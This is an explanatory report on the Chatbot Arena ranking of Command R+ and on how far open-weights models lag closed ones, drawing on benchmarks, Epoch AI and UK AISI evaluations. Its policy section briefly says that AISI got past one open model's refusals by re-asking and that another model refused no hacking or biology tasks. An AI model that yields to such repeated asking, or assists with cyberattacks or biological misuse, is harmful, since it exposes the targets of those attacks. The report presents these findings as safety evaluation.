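GPT-4-0613 had been collecting votes since 2023, while all of Command R+'s votes came from a few days in April 2024. If voters had changed their standards in between, the two ratings might not be comparable. Chen and colleagues tested for this with 1.26 million votes from the public log, all on pairs of models that had stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024.

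Voters became harsher over time. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month, and by 1.9 points a month in 2024. The share rose among returning voters, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Harder prompts, changes to the website and changes in answer length did not account for the increase.

But voters preferred the stronger model in a pair at about the same rate throughout January to August 2024. It won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, and the 95% interval allows for a change of at most 1.9 percentage points either way over that period. The share was less steady in 2023, when it fell over the first months before settling in December.

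Rising standards are therefore unlikely to explain why Command R+ ranked above GPT-4-0613. However, these figures are averages over many pairs and could hide opposite shifts in individual pairs. Preferences can also be stable but biased. If voters liked long answers in both January and August 2024, the ranking would stay the same but overrate the same models throughout.

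## What did the result show about the gap between open and closed models?

In April 2024, the best open-weights model was about 60 rating points behind the best closed one and had just caught up with a GPT-4 version that was almost 13 months old. It was further behind on harder tasks. The gap between open and closed models can look quite different depending on whether it is measured in rating points, months or task results.

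### The gap in April 2024

In May 2023, Vicuna-13B was 191 rating points behind the leader, GPT-4. Under the rating formula, that gap corresponds to winning about 25% of the votes between the two. By late March 2024, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat was 105 points behind Claude 3 Opus, which corresponds to 35%. Command R+ cut the deficit to the leader to 59 points, or 42%. The gap clearly narrowed, though the comparison is loose because the 2023 figure comes from the older Elo method and a much smaller field.

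The new GPT-4 Turbo took first place two days later. According to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena benchmark* (2024), LMSYS found it especially strong in coding and reasoning, though Claude 3 Opus stayed ahead on prompts of more than 500 tokens.

The result put open models five months or nearly 13 months behind closed ones, depending on how the gap is counted. LMSYS ranked Command R+ level with OpenAI's first GPT-4 snapshot on 9 April 2024, nearly 13 months after that snapshot's date of 14 March 2023. However, no closed model rated clearly above the snapshot until the first GPT-4 Turbo preview on 6 November 2023, five months before the Command R+ ranking. Published estimates of the lag differ partly because researchers count it differently.

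The gap between open and closed models depended on the task. Command R+ was well behind GPT-4 on MMLU and lost to both older GPT-4 snapshots on Arena-Hard. Qwen1.5-72B, already an open model, did at least as well as Command R+ on both tests, so Command R+ did not narrow the gap there. Its 46-point lead over Qwen on Chatbot Arena reflected voters' preferences. On citations and tool use, Command R+ beat GPT-4 Turbo in some tests and had no gap to close.

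### Was the gap closing?

Ruder thought the gap had narrowed. The launch post described Command R+ as "A GPT-4 Level Model on Your Computer" and as the first model near GPT-4's performance that researchers could download. It could generate 111 tokens per second locally with the right set-up, but not on an ordinary graphics card.

Command R+ had caught up with GPT-4-0314, an old version of GPT-4, but the best closed models had since improved. Even a much less expensive closed model had reached a similar level. The Decoder had pointed out in March that Claude 3 Haiku was about as good by the Arena's votes, at roughly a tenth of GPT-4's price. Interconnects has since described open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

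Both readings can be checked against later data. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scores 150 on this index. The index has no score for Command R+ but includes most of the major open releases that followed. The last two columns below are calculated from Epoch AI's May 2026 scores and release dates.

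| Open-weights model | Release | ECI | Best closed model at the time | Points behind | Months since a closed model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 18 April 2024 | 122.7 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 127.8 | 5 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.1 | o1, 142.8 | 10 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.9 | o1, 142.8 | 3 | 1.1 |
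| Qwen3-235B, July version (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3-pro, 148.1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6 | 5.1 |

Meta released Llama 3 70B nine days after the Command R+ ranking. On fixed tests, it scored slightly above GPT-4-0613 (121.8) and below GPT-4-0314 (126.0). This placement is close to that of Command R+ on the Arena, although the confidence intervals of all three models overlap on the fixed tests. An open model thus came close to the older GPT-4 snapshots on such tests by mid-April 2024, which makes the Arena result look less like a fluke of voting, even if Command R+ itself did worse on them.

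The frontier moved slowly in this period, so the objection about a moving frontier is weak. It rose by only four points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, while open models gained 16 points in about a year, from Llama 2 70B in July 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B. So although Llama 3.1 405B took 16 months to pass the original GPT-4, it was only about a month behind the best closed model. Ruder was right that the gap was closing, and over the next three months it nearly disappeared.

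The gap then reopened. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, raised the frontier to 142.8 by December 2024, 13 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training, was ten points behind when it was released. DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, closed most of that gap 25 days later. By late 2025 the gap was back to seven points. Since April 2024, the gap has not shrunk steadily, because closed developers have kept finding something new and open developers have then copied it.

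These scores are approximate. The 95% interval for Llama 3.1 405B is 126.5 to 133.6, so although it scored one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two were about level. Some closed models, including the GPT-4 Turbo previews, have no score.

The Arena's ratings show a similar history. Tunguz (2026) compares the best open and closed ratings over time and reports that closed models had an enormous lead in 2023, that the two groups stayed close for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1, and that closed models pulled ahead again in 2026 with GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5.

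Ruder's claim about local machines also came true, with models smaller than Command R+. Google's Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, scores 131.1, five points above the original GPT-4. At four bits per parameter, its weights take about 14 gigabytes, so they fit on one good consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough for such cards match the frontier within a year.

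### When open models matched GPT-4 on other tests

The Arena gave an earlier date than most tests did. Matuschak, in *LLaMa*, dates the first open match on three standard tests, MMLU, the school mathematics set GSM8K and the programming set HumanEval, to July 2024, about 16 months after GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6% on MMLU, two points above GPT-4, and 89.0% on HumanEval, 22 points above it. TIME, reporting on a study by Epoch AI in November 2024, gave the same model and the same 16 months. *WeirdML*, a test made of unusual machine-learning problems, also shows Llama 3.1 405B as the model that replicated GPT-4's ability, after more than a year, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

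So the Arena match came three and a half months before the match on these other measures. This fits the evidence on harder prompts that it was easier to write answers voters liked as much as GPT-4's than to solve the problems GPT-4 could solve.

Single tests can mislead in the other direction too. The smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, beat the original GPT-4 on HumanEval by almost six points, but it scores 115.5 on Epoch AI's index, about ten points below GPT-4. Anyone relying on HumanEval alone would have concluded that a model small enough to run on a laptop had matched GPT-4 by the summer of 2024.

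### How long is the lag?

In the study that TIME reported, lead researcher Ben Cottier estimated that the best open models were about a year behind closed ones. A year later, Epoch AI calculated an average lag of three months, or about seven index points. Much of the nine-month difference probably comes from the method rather than from open models catching up, because the three-month average goes back to January 2023 and so includes nearly two years before Cottier's estimate.

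Epoch AI explained its method when it repeated the exercise in May 2026. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This lenient test gave an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher gave six months. The average gap was eight points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

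The choice of tests matters as much as the counting. DeepSeek-V3 shows how much:

- On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, it was 9.8 months behind, because it only matched Claude 3 Opus. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, lists this as the widest gap on record.
- SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found it about level with GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5. GPT-4o was then seven months old.
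- On Epoch AI's index it scored above both of those closed models, and a better one had existed for three and a half months.

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It finds the smallest gap around DeepSeek-R1's release. Epoch AI suggests that open developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. I would therefore trust the longer estimates more as a guide to how open models do on unfamiliar work, although eight benchmarks are not many.

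### The position in late 2026

In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched a current OpenAI model on the Arena, which people had sometimes wrongly credited Command R+ with doing. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ranked above the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had been at the frontier weeks earlier. K3 was not yet downloadable, but Moonshot had said it would release the weights at the end of that month. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* predicted that the model would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek-R1, and reported that it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index.

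Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open model on that index in June, before Kimi K3. It matched GPT-5.4, so yaroslavvb put it 3.4 months behind the closed models.

The lag is longer for some abilities. In September, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models judge photos of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model in its cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind.

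The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested hacking ability in more detail. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI estimates that leading open-weights models lag by 4 to 7 months overall, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of what it is doing in long tasks.

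These figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. Labs sometimes keep their strongest models private, for safety or commercial reasons, so the true gap is probably larger. The same was true in 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o five weeks after Command R+'s ranking, and very likely had much of it working when the ranking came out.

### Why the lag matters for policy

A developer can withdraw a closed model, ban a user or add a filter when a new danger appears, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, and users can remove the safeguards trained into them. Once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, the lag before open models match it therefore limits how long developers can control access to it. AISI calls this period preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses. The safeguards in open models can be weak. AISI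 got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Whether the lag is growing or shrinking also affects what governments can usefully regulate. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that if it grows, regulators can concentrate on closed developers, who will meet any new danger first. If it shrinks, they also have to deal with open models, which no single organisation controls after release. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this point has already arrived for hacking, and that organisations should prepare for attackers with capable AI. AISI's results support the advice to prepare, but they don't show that open models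 had matched closed models' large jump in hacking ability in April 2026.

Open weights also have concrete benefits. AISI notes that users can host a model privately, with no data going back to the developer, and adapt it to a particular job. No provider can change or retire their copy, which matters for research because an experiment on a closed snapshot cannot be repeated once its developer withdraws it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights themselves. Open models can also cost less to use. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

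Open models also put pressure on closed developers' prices. Axios noted that Moonshot priced Kimi K3 well below competing models. Seger told TIME that open communities bring in a more varied and widely spread group of developers, and that the AI in India's public services runs almost entirely on open models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face argued that society needs an open version of any model that becomes basic infrastructure, so that outsiders can trace its faults. A shorter lag brings these benefits sooner but leaves defenders less time. AISI recommends neither a particular lag nor a ban on open releases. It favours combining safeguards in training, auditing and access, but acknowledges that none of them guarantees safety.

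### Cohere's Command A+

Cohere later fell behind the leading open models. It released Command A+ in May 2026, and *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) gave the model 37 points on Artificial Analysis' index, about the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had listed the two best open models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60.

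Command A+ is weak on hard science and programming but good at declining to respond when it lacks the answer. It answered only 9% of the questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, but its 86% score for avoiding false answers was the best of any model. It is also fast, generating about 281 tokens per second on Cohere's own service.

The licence has changed more than the ranking has. Epoch AI lists Command A, released in March 2025, as non-commercial, like Command R+. But Command A+ has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets a company run the model for paying customers, modify it and sell the result without a separate agreement with Cohere.
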